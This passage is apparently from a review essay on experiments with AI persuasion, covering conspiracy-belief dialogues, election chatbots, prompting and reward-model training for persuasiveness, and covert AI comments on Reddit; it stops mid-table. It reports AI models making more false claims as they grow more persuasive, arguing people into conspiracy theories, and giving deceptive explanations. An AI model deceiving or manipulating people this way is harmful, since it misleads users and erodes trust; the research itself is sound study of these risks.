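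The finding about inferences is not strong enough to rely on heavily. The association was clear when the researchers measured inferences as a share of the AI's claims, but it could have been chance when they counted inferential claims instead. They also did not randomly assign people to conversations with more inferences. Inferences made up a larger share of the AI's claims against theories that were false or mostly false (9.4%) than against theories that were partly true (6.8%). False theories are presumably easier to refute, which might explain both the extra inferences and the larger change in belief.

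The two experiments also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of inference. In the second, the inferential share was four times as high and the full conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points instead of 10.9. But GPT-5.2, the model used in the second, also made many more claims altogether and was newer and presumably better in other ways.

In a separate analysis, Costello and colleagues rated the AI's opening messages on 16 persuasion strategies and grouped these into five broader ones. The "Facts & Evidence" group was the best predictor of how far belief fell. Belief fell by about 4.9 points more when a message scored one standard deviation higher on it. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference.

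The "Facts & Evidence" score partly reflects reasoning, though. The three strategies that contributed most to it were offering alternative explanations, pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies, and presenting conflicting evidence. In the baseline version, messages with more specific empirical claims scored somewhat *lower* (a correlation of −0.30), so the score seems to track rebuttal more than the supply of facts. Citing sources and experts also predicted larger drops in belief, by about 3.2 points per standard deviation, and messages that did this tended to contain more specific facts. There is therefore evidence for both argument and facts, but it is only correlational.

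Adding more facts doesn't in itself seem to make the AI more persuasive, at least at these levels. The Concise version contained about a third fewer claims than the baseline and appeared to work at least as well. The single message in the second experiment averaged 19 claims, compared with 44 in the full conversation, and had most of the same persuasive effect.

People who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory, or had discussed it with people who disagreed, changed their beliefs about as much as everyone else. If the effect came only from new information, we might expect their beliefs to change less. But they may have heard many weak arguments without having heard the AI's, and the questions didn't cover that.

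### What participants said had persuaded them

After the first experiment, people whose rating had fallen explained what had persuaded them, and the others explained why they were not persuaded. Costello and colleagues analysed 1,058 of these explanations, excluding those from the No Facts condition. Persuaded participants mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

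This supports the view that people respond to the content of what an AI says, but it doesn't separate facts from reasoning, because the researchers put everyone who mentioned data, logic, common sense, or the AI's answers to their doubts in a single category. Two invented examples, "it gave me the actual temperature of the fire" and "it made me see that my theory didn't add up", would both go into that category. However, about 5% of the persuaded participants mentioned one recognisable piece of reasoning, that a large conspiracy would be impossible to hide.

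The explanations have other weaknesses. People were asked what they had found persuasive in the AI's comments, which makes them more likely to name something the AI said than a reason such as wanting to seem reasonable. A few people whose ratings had fallen slightly denied that the AI had persuaded them at all, and they may have been right, because ratings vary a little by chance.

In the No Facts version, 24% of participants complained that the AI had strayed from the subject or engaged only superficially, compared with 4% in the other versions. Another complaint, insufficient evidence, came from 18%, compared with 7%. People apparently noticed when the AI stopped answering them. This fits either explanation, because the AI could fail to answer people by offering no evidence or by ignoring their reasoning.

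### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

It is perhaps unsurprising that evidence matters to beliefs about conspiracies, since these are beliefs about what happened. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied attitudes to political candidates, where we might expect loyalties and values to matter more.

In a US experiment before the 2024 presidential election, about 2,300 participants each talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Science in Poland reports that the experiment's effects were roughly four times as large as those measured for traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

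In experiments in Canada and Poland, researchers told some of the chatbots not to use facts. In the week before Canada's April 2025 election, participants talked with a chatbot that supported either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, the chatbot supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, and the conversations took place in the two weeks before the first round of the presidential election in May. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates from 0 to 100, and the table shows the difference in final ratings between the groups that talked with each candidate's chatbot.

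| Country | Participants | Gap with ordinary chatbots | Gap with chatbots barred from using facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

These gaps are about twice the effect of one chatbot, because the two chatbots moved people in opposite directions. Each ordinary chatbot moved people by about 5 points towards its candidate. Without facts, the Canadian chatbots moved people by 2.0 and 2.5 points, and the Polish ones by 1.9 and 0.4 points.

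When the chatbot for Nawrocki couldn't use facts, his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski after talking with it. They may have taken its vague case for him as a sign that no stronger case existed, although this is a guess about a single subgroup.

Results for voting intentions were less clear. In Canada, people who had talked with the ordinary pro-Poilievre chatbot were 9.8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Poilievre than people who had talked with the pro-Carney one. When the chatbots argued without facts, the difference was 2.9 points. The drop in persuasion from removing facts could have been due to chance for intentions to vote for Carney, and for either candidate in the first round in Poland. Stated votes change less easily than ratings do, so effects on them are harder to detect.

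These experiments make it less likely that the conspiracy result is specific to conspiracy theories or to beliefs about the past. But they have the same confound. According to the supplement to Lin and colleagues' article, the restricted chatbots had to avoid "facts, evidence, or reason-based strategies". So a chatbot could neither cite Poilievre's housing policy nor argue from what voters already knew about housing.

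Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the chatbots' facts weren't always accurate, especially when they supported right-wing positions.

The results may also apply less well outside experiments. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people this made no detectable difference, so it may not be a serious problem. It probably matters more that volunteers read what the chatbot wrote, whereas a voter at home can close the chat.

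### Customised messages, engagement and stories

Things other than facts and reasoning might make a message persuasive. Campaigners often believe that tailoring a message to its recipient helps. Psychologists call thinking hard about a message *elaboration*, and a well-known theory, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, predicts that it leads to larger and longer-lasting changes in attitude.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested both ideas in two experiments with GPT-4. One had 1,862 participants and was about immigration. The other had 1,819 and was about teachers' political views in the classroom. The AI always argued against the participant's own position, in one of four ways:

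- a single generic message
- a single message customised to the participant's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI encouraged people to find their own reasons for changing their minds

Persuasion did not increase in that order, although the researchers had predicted it would. All four approaches changed attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups, and neither customising the message nor having a conversation was clearly better than sending a generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points or more, so any advantage was probably small.

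Motivational interviews are meant to draw reasons out of people instead of supplying them. Argyle and colleagues checked that the arguments were similar in content across the four approaches, so the interviews probably conveyed much of the same material by asking questions. Because the experiments varied how the AI delivered its case but always gave it one, they don't show whether the interviews would work without new facts. If they did, reasoning from what people already believe could be about as persuasive as an ordinary message, which would count against the importance of facts.

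Other experiments have also found little benefit from personalising messages. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each user and found that its targeted messages were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones. In Lin and colleagues' experiment in Poland, stopping the chatbot from personalising its case shrank the gap between the two candidates' audiences by 1.6 points, which could be chance, while stopping it from using facts shrank the gap by 7.7 points.

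But customising a message to someone's age or politics is different from answering the reasons they have given. The conspiracy chatbots always answered the participant's reasons, even when they sent only one message. Costello and colleagues had no version that used the same sort of evidence but ignored what the participant had written. Such a version would be worth testing, because a reply to someone's actual reasons may need a different argument as well as different facts.

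Stories did not measurably change belief in conspiracy theories, but one experiment seems to suggest that persuasion through stories lasts. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, reports an experiment on attitudes to a legal market in kidneys. The 632 participants either wrote a paragraph about their views or talked with GPT-3.5, which argued for a legal market by appealing to overall welfare, moral duty or emotion, or by telling a story. All four styles made people more favourable immediately afterwards. The two styles Sheen classes as rational (welfare and duty) moved people by 0.55 points on a 9-point scale, and the other two by 0.58.

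Seven weeks later, the styles did not differ significantly from one another. Stories were the only style after which people's attitudes still differed significantly from where they had started, but this is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer. The change was 0.22 standard deviations for stories (p = .045) and 0.19 for welfare arguments (p = .08). By then, the people who had talked with the chatbot no longer differed significantly from the control group either, perhaps because many participants had dropped out.

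Sheen's second experiment, with 867 people and GPT-4o, included a memory test a week after the conversation. People who remembered the conversation more vividly had become more favourable to the policy, but accurately remembering the argument made no difference. If this is right, people can keep a new attitude after forgetting the reasons for it. They might then sincerely say that an AI's reasoning never changed their mind.

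### An experiment that would separate facts from reasoning

Researchers could separate the effects of facts and reasoning by varying each independently. Some participants would get new facts and others would not, and within each group, some would get the AI's reasoning and others would not. The AI would state the same conclusion in all four groups, so the conclusion alone could not explain differences between them. Messages about the moon landing might contain the following.

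| | No stated reasoning | Stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **No new facts** | Only the conclusion that the landing happened | A hoax would have needed thousands of people to keep a secret for decades |
| **New facts** | The flag had a rod along its top edge | The flag had a rod along its top edge, so it could stand out without any wind |

Comparing the two cells on the left would show how much the fact adds to the AI's unsupported claim. Comparing the two on the top row would show how persuasive reasoning is when it uses only things people already know, and comparing the two on the bottom row would show whether spelling out an inference makes a fact more persuasive. The researchers would first have to ask what each participant believed, because someone who has no idea how many people worked on the Apollo programme would be learning a fact from the argument about secrecy.

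The conspiracy experiments suggest some practical improvements. Since a single message keeps most of the effect, the researchers could check every message before anyone read it and remove stray facts or arguments. They could also keep the messages the same length. Costello and colleagues propose varying several features of the evidence in combination, including its amount, selection, specificity and sourcing, but they don't include whether the AI draws the inference.

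Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the No Facts version, which had 129 people. Going by the precision of the existing experiments, about 630 people in total would be enough to detect a 5-point effect of either ingredient on its own. Testing whether facts work 5 points better with reasoning would take about 630 in each of the four groups, or about 2,500 altogether.

Even then, the researchers could remove only the AI's reasoning, not the reader's. Someone who learns about the rod may realise without help why the flag stood out. If the fact alone persuaded people as well as the fact with its explanation, reasoning may have been unnecessary, or people may have done it themselves. The researchers could partly distinguish these possibilities by including some facts whose relevance is hard to see and by asking people afterwards what they thought each fact showed.

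## How the number and the truth of factual claims affect persuasion

An AI persuades less when it isn't allowed to use facts, but using more facts might not make it more persuasive. One good fact about evictions might be enough to persuade a tenant to support a rent cap, and the next twenty might add nothing. Researchers can test this by varying how many facts the AI supplies. If they also check the facts, they can test whether false claims persuade as well as true ones.

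Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, did both in the British experiments on 19 models and 707 political issues. The experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part in more than one experiment. *Science*, which published the article, issued a correction in February 2026 that separates the two figures. News reports often say that almost 77,000 people took part, but that is the number of responses.

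The researchers recruited UK adults online between December 2024 and May 2025. They used the standard design, with a control group and ratings from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

### Eight ways to argue for a policy

Before each conversation, a computer randomly chose one of eight instructions for the model. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as it could. The *information prompt* was to supply plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. Five others were to tell stories, show that other people support the policy ("norms"), use techniques from UK Parliament debates, connect the policy with the listener's own moral values ("moral reframing"), or get people to talk about their views before arguing ("deep canvassing", a method from doorstep campaigning). The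 last instruction described all of these strategies and let the model choose.

The table compares each instruction with the basic one. The third experiment has its own columns because it used the most advanced models.

| Instruction | Effect compared with basic, all experiments (points) | Effect compared with basic, third experiment (points) | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
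| Information | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Norms | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

The basic instruction moved people by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the information prompt moved them by 10.6, or 27% more. This is evidence against theories that facts do little to change political opinions because people reason to defend their own side. If those theories were right, appeals to people's values or identities should have worked better than facts, but they worked worse.

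However, the other instructions also worked. Moral reframing moved people by about 7.6 points and deep canvassing by about 6.8, although models following either instruction averaged only one or two checkable claims per conversation. These models therefore had roughly two thirds of the effect of one that supplied as many facts as it could. In the No Facts conspiracy conversations, only about a quarter of the effect remained, but those instructions also barred reasoning. Some of the effect of moral reframing and deep canvassing may have come from reasons that contain no checkable claim, such as an appeal to fairness, and some from people's wish to please the researchers.

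Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations to check whether the models had followed their instructions. Under each instruction, the models used the assigned strategy more than any other, although no human checked the grades. The researchers warn that storytelling and deep canvassing may work better for human persuaders than for AI, perhaps because people see AI as less empathic.

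### How closely persuasion follows the number of claims

The researchers used GPT-4o to identify every checkable claim in the conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their average counts agreed closely with the model's (a correlation of 0.87). The researchers then compared persuasion with *claim density*, the number of factual claims in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (plausible range 0.23 to 0.38).

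Comparing averages for whole instructions, rather than single conversations, avoids confusing cause and effect. Someone who is already being persuaded might ask more questions and so hear more claims, in which case the persuasion would be producing the claims. Assigning the instructions at random rules this out. But there are only eight instructions to compare, so although the correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, the data are compatible with almost anything from 0.09 to 0.99.

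The instructions also changed much besides the number of claims. In the third experiment, models following the norms instruction made almost three times as many claims as those following the basic one, yet were slightly less persuasive. Many of their claims were presumably about how many people support a policy, so the kind of fact the AI supplies seems to matter.

Each extra claim may also persuade less once there are many. In the earlier rounds of conversations, the information prompt produced about six more claims than the basic instruction and increased persuasion by between 1.4 and 2.7 points. In the third experiment, it produced 17 more claims but increased persuasion by only 2.8 points. This comparison is rough because the models differed.

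The number of claims in a message might help explain why experiments disagree about whether conversations persuade people more than single messages do. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversations, and in the conspiracy experiments a single message had most of the effect of a conversation. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were more persuasive than messages written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Their messages were only 200 words long, whereas the single messages about conspiracies averaged 19 claims. If people respond mainly to content, a conversation should have a large advantage only over a message that leaves out most of that content.

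The effects faded, but not completely. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

### Training models to be more persuasive

*Post-training* is training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main collection of text. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds on a small and a large version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. In the first, the models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no clear difference to persuasion (+0.3 points).

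The other method, *reward modelling*, worked much better. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. Llama then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the predictor selected the one it rated highest. This added 2.3 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it made the small Llama as persuasive as GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model, by raising its effect from 5.9 points to 9.0, or by 51%. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the selection to make much difference.

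With reward modelling, the Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain. The predictor must have been choosing replies mostly for some other quality, such as clearer reasoning or facts that suited the person better.

Claim density could explain more of the difference between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. Without the information prompt, the newer version made 9.4 claims per conversation and the older one made 2.9. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 2 of the 3.5 points.

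Other ways of making the AI more persuasive had smaller effects. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive, and giving the AI information about the person it was talking to added about 0.4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion across all the combinations of model, training and instruction they tried. Among models that AI companies had post-trained themselves, it accounts for 75%. These figures measure how well the number of claims predicts persuasion. They would overstate how much the claims themselves cause persuasion if the training and prompting that added claims also improved the AI's arguments.

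### Newer models that gained nothing from the information prompt

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven newer models. The chatbots argued about raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges. In August 2025, they argued for the tuition policy and against the higher minimum wage. In November, they argued against whatever view the participant already held.

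Some chatbots were told only to persuade, and others were given an information prompt. In August, that prompt was identical to the one used in the British experiments. The table shows how many percentage points each chatbot added to the share of people on the side it argued for. These figures are not comparable with points on a 0–100 rating scale.

| Experiment | Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
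|---|---|---|---|
| August | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| August | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| August | Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| August | GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| November | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| November | Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| November | Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| November | GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The information prompt was no better overall, and it made both GPT models much less persuasive. The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough that they could be due to chance. The difference for Gemini could also be due to chance, and it changed direction between the two experiments.

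Chen and colleagues probably did not miss an improvement as large as the one in Britain. In August, a 27% improvement would have added 5.7 points on tuition and 3.6 points on the minimum wage, but the standard errors are consistent with gains of at most about 2 and 3 points, respectively.

Newer models may already use so many facts that asking for more does little to make them more persuasive. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the November conversations for their use of ten persuasion strategies, though they did not count claims. The information prompt led the models to use more sources, evidence and numbers, and fewer appeals to values. So the models seem to have followed the instruction without becoming more persuasive.

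That does not explain the decline in the GPT models. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to do something, such as sign a petition or call a representative. Across all the rated conversations, attitudes moved further when the chatbot did this, but not when it used more sources and numbers. The information prompt may therefore have replaced a more persuasive tactic with facts.

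I would not put much weight on the ratings, though. A chatbot has more reason to suggest a petition to someone who already agrees with it, so the agreement may have come before the suggestion. Changes were smaller in conversations with more rebuttal, but a chatbot has more to rebut when someone is resisting. Chen and colleagues did not assign these strategies at random, and they warn against reading the results as causal.

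The choice of issues may also matter, because a new fact should make more difference to someone who knows less. Many Americans have heard the main facts about the minimum wage, whereas the British experiments included hundreds of issues that many participants had probably thought little about.

The conspiracy experiments provide weaker counter-evidence. Short replies made a third fewer claims and worked about as well, but at 0.30 points per claim we would expect them to lose less than 3 points, a difference too small for that experiment to detect.

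### Why more claims might persuade

If making more claims does make an AI more persuasive, at least for some models and issues, this could happen in several ways. These have different implications for whether people weigh what the AI tells them.

The simplest is *accumulation*. Each claim gives the tenant a little more reason to support the cap, so twenty claims move her about twice as far as ten. She is weighing evidence, though she may take each piece on trust.

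A longer list may also persuade her through a *lucky hit*, because it is more likely to include a claim that matters to her. Most of the twenty claims do nothing for her, but one happens to be about evictions of pensioners, and she worries about her elderly neighbour. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of mattering to her, the chance that at least one of *n* claims does is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five claims, 65% for ten, 88% for twenty and 99% for forty. The first few claims therefore add much more than the last few.

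Or the tenant may not weigh the claims at all. She sees a long list, gets an *impression of strength*, and concludes there must be a good case for the cap. This is close to deference, since it depends on how well informed the chatbot seems.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, the psychologists who developed the Elaboration Likelihood Model, tested this last idea in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984). Students read three or nine arguments for a new exam, either all strong or all weak. Some students thought the exam would affect them, and others thought it would not. Those with nothing at stake agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Those with something at stake paid attention to quality, and agreed more after nine arguments only when the arguments were strong.

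Researchers could run a similar experiment with an AI. They would collect many true claims about each issue and ask people outside the experiment to rate how convincing each one was. They would then randomly assign each participant's chatbot to use five, ten, twenty or forty claims, and to use either strong or weak ones. The chatbot would have to reach the same conclusion at roughly the same length each time, because a longer message might persuade simply by being longer.

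If each claim adds to the persuasive effect, more strong claims should keep increasing it until people approach the end of the scale, and most people should move a little. If persuasion depends on a claim happening to address a person's particular concern, the gains from adding claims should shrink quickly, and a few people should move a lot while many don't move at all. One claim chosen to address a participant's stated worry might then work as well as twenty chosen at random. If people respond to the impression that a case is strong, weak claims should work nearly as well as strong ones, especially among people who care little about the issue.

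The shape of the curve alone would not be enough, because gains could also shrink if people get tired of reading or if later claims repeat earlier ones. Better tests would vary the strength of the claims and match them to people's worries.

The existing evidence doesn't clearly favour any one explanation. The British experiments assigned issues at random, so many people probably had little at stake, and Petty and Cacioppo's results suggest that sheer quantity works in those conditions. Participants also rated how far they agreed with "I feel like I learned a lot", and across the eight instructions these ratings correlated strongly with persuasion (0.90). We would expect this if an impression of strength matters, but presumably also if people had really learned something.

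On the other hand, the norms instruction produced many claims but was no more persuasive than the basic instruction, which is odd if people respond to the number of claims. Reward modelling made the AI much more persuasive with hardly any extra claims, so the choice of content matters as well as the amount. Each extra claim also seems to add less than the one before, which fits better with the idea that more claims raise the chance of including one that convinces the person than with the idea that every claim adds a steady amount. I suspect all three explanations play some part, and that their importance depends on how much people care about the issue.

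Hackenburg and colleagues could begin to test whether the information prompt persuades by giving an impression of strength, using data they already have. In the later experiments, they asked people how important the issue was to them. If the prompt worked mainly on people who thought the issue unimportant, that would be some evidence for this explanation.

### More persuasive models made more false claims

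Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated well with those of the two fact-checkers (0.84). They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, a lenient standard that 81% of the claims met.

Accuracy was lower where persuasion was higher. The table shows results from the third experiment. Each arrow goes from the average for the other seven prompts to the result for the information prompt.

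| Model | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (points) | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 82% → 72% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 78% → 62% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 73% → 45% |

Every model became less accurate when given the information prompt, even though the prompt specified high-quality facts. Perhaps a model uses the best-known facts first and then, to supply more, adds claims it recalls inaccurately or makes up.

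Post-training with reward modelling made the Llama models more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Training the models to imitate persuasive conversations raised that share by 4.9 points without making them clearly more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the August 2024 version.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instruction. It would be 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 across all conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

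None of this shows that the false claims themselves persuaded people. They could be a by-product of making many claims. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama model to use made-up information. This did not make it more persuasive (the effect fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance). But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a poor test of how persuasive an AI is when it uses false claims freely.

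Comparing all the experimental conditions is more informative. In the third experiment, each additional claim was associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion, but with the total number of claims held constant, each inaccurate claim was associated with 0.30 fewer points. Taken at face value, an accurate claim added 0.31 points and an inaccurate one added almost nothing. In the second experiment, the corresponding estimates were 0.49 and 0.14 points, although that difference could be due to chance.

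People may have found the false claims less plausible, even without looking them up. If so, they were judging the claims themselves to some extent, and not only responding to how many there were. But the false claims were not assigned at random, so models that make many errors may be less persuasive for other reasons. In the third experiment, for instance, Grok-3 made by far the most claims and got the most wrong, but persuaded less than GPT-4.5. Its errors may have made it less persuasive, or it may be worse at arguing.

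AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes David Rand, a senior researcher on the British experiments, as saying that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Checking each claim for accuracy would not reveal what was left out. For example, a chatbot might correctly tell the tenant that evictions fell after a neighbouring city capped rents, but not mention that builders then stopped putting up flats.

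### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

Most political issues have plenty of facts on both sides, so an AI can usually find some for whichever side it has to defend. The evidence is mostly against false conspiracy theories, so they are a harder test of whether an AI needs true claims to persuade people.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue either for or against it. The researchers first used a version without OpenAI's usual safeguards, which followed the instructions in almost every conversation. It raised belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one. Standard GPT-4o had very similar effects.

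People who heard the AI promote the conspiracy theory also rated it more favourably than those who heard it argue against the theory, and their trust in AI rose more. So, at least in a single conversation, being misled did not make people think less of the AI. This differs from the quiz in which people became warier of Claude after it argued for answers they knew were wrong. The participants here were unsure from the start and knew less that could help them spot false claims.

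Truth did have an advantage in producing large changes in belief, which an average would hide. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* reports that arguing against a conspiracy theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far. Arguing for a theory produced more small changes, persuading many people that it might be partly true. The AI was better at getting people to abandon a theory than at turning doubters into firm believers.

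In another condition, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, which made it much less able to increase belief in conspiracy theories. False or misleading claims therefore seem to have been important here, even though they added little in the political experiments. The two results are compatible, because inventing facts may not help when there are already enough true ones to make a case, and there are few true facts that support a false claim.

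But the restriction may have done more than remove false claims. An AI that has to be accurate may also hedge, mention opposing evidence, or argue less forcefully. Researchers could separate these effects by letting the AI argue as forcefully as before and having someone remove the false claims from each message before the participant sees it.

After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, participants had a second one in which the AI corrected what it had told them, and this undid the increase in belief. One participant was hesitant about "chemtrails", the theory that the trails behind aircraft contain chemicals released in secret. GPT-4o made that person nearly certain of the theory, and the correction then brought their belief below where it had started. This is reassuring about people's willingness to change their minds again, but outside an experiment nobody arranges a second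 conversation to correct the first.

### False answers with and without reasons

The conspiracy experiments show that an AI can argue people into false beliefs, but they don't show whether its arguments persuade people more than its assertion alone would. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry et al., 2024) came closer to testing this. Its 1,192 participants each judged 20 items with an AI that classified each one as true or false. The AI could be honest or deceptive, and it gave either just its verdict or its verdict with an explanation.

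Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than deceptive verdicts alone. With a verdict alone, people have only the AI's word to go on, so this is evidence that giving reasons makes the AI more persuasive. People were not simply adopting whatever the AI told them, because then the verdict would have worked just as well without the explanation. But the explanations could also contain new facts, so we can't credit the reasoning alone.

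Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, but this doesn't show that people prefer falsehood. As in the quiz with Claude, participants may have started with more right answers than wrong ones, which would have given deceptive explanations more answers to change. Deceptive explanations may also have been more surprising or written more confidently.

Danry and colleagues also compared logically valid explanations with invalid ones, in which the reason given did not support the verdict. An invented example of an invalid explanation is "this city's rents have doubled, because it has a famous cathedral." People found the invalid explanations less credible, so at least some of the time they noticed whether a reason supported the conclusion, even when they had no way to check whether the reason was true.

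## AI compared with human persuaders

Comparing AI with human persuaders is another way to test why AI is persuasive. Someone arguing for a rent cap may reason about rents and wages as well as a chatbot does, but can't recall and type twenty statistics in a few seconds. If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, it should be more persuasive than people when it can provide much more information than they can, and lose that advantage when it can't.

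The result also depends on which AI and which people are compared. Models from 2023 were usually about as persuasive as ordinary people. But Hackenburg and Ibrahim point out that the human messages in earlier comparisons came from non-experts on crowdsourcing sites and could be poor. Models from 2025 and 2026 have out-persuaded champion debaters.

### Debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either each other or GPT-4 between December 2023 and April 2024. Their 2024 working paper on the same debates, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, gives the model as gpt-4-0613, a version from June 2023.

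Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. A computer then randomly assigned each participant an opponent and a side to defend. They had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, and then rated the proposition again. Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

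Without those details, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human. Participants had 22% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after debating GPT-4 than after debating a human, but this difference could easily be chance (plausible range −16% to +77%). When GPT-4 had the details, the odds were 81% higher than with a human opponent, and GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time, leaving out ties. The same details did not measurably help human opponents.

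Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' article originally concluded that personal details had made GPT-4 more persuasive. Their *Author Correction* (September 2026) reported a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the details was not statistically significant (p = .07, not .04). GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than humans, but the details may not have been the reason.

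The design also makes "persuasion" hard to interpret. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, participants tended to move towards the side they had defended, even if they hadn't chosen it. They seem to have partly persuaded themselves, so an opponent had to counteract that effect to change their minds.

In 2023, GPT-4 matched human persuaders while writing less than they did. Its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. It relied heavily on logic and facts, while people told more stories and expressed more support and trust. However, the people were crowd workers with a few minutes to think.

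Participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three quarters of the time, and those who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's side. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to concede to an opponent who isn't a person. But participants may also have guessed that they were debating an AI because the arguments were good.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, also found little difference between GPT-4 and people. In their main experiment, 200 Hebrew speakers answered five policy questions, then either chatted with a partner on Telegram or read paragraphs the partner had written. They changed 19% of their answers after chatting with the bot and 24% after chatting with a person. After reading, the figures were 18% and 21%, respectively. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.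 The bot also had instructions to be assertive, while the people only had to cover all the topics, so the comparison wasn't quite even.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

The next models seemed to do far better in an experiment that caused a scandal. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The original poster awards a "delta" to any reply that leads them to reconsider, even partly.

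The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes comments on 1,061 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI. The first received only the post. The second also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's Reddit history. Both used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all released in 2024. The third was a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.

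| Source of comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Human commenters | 2.7% |
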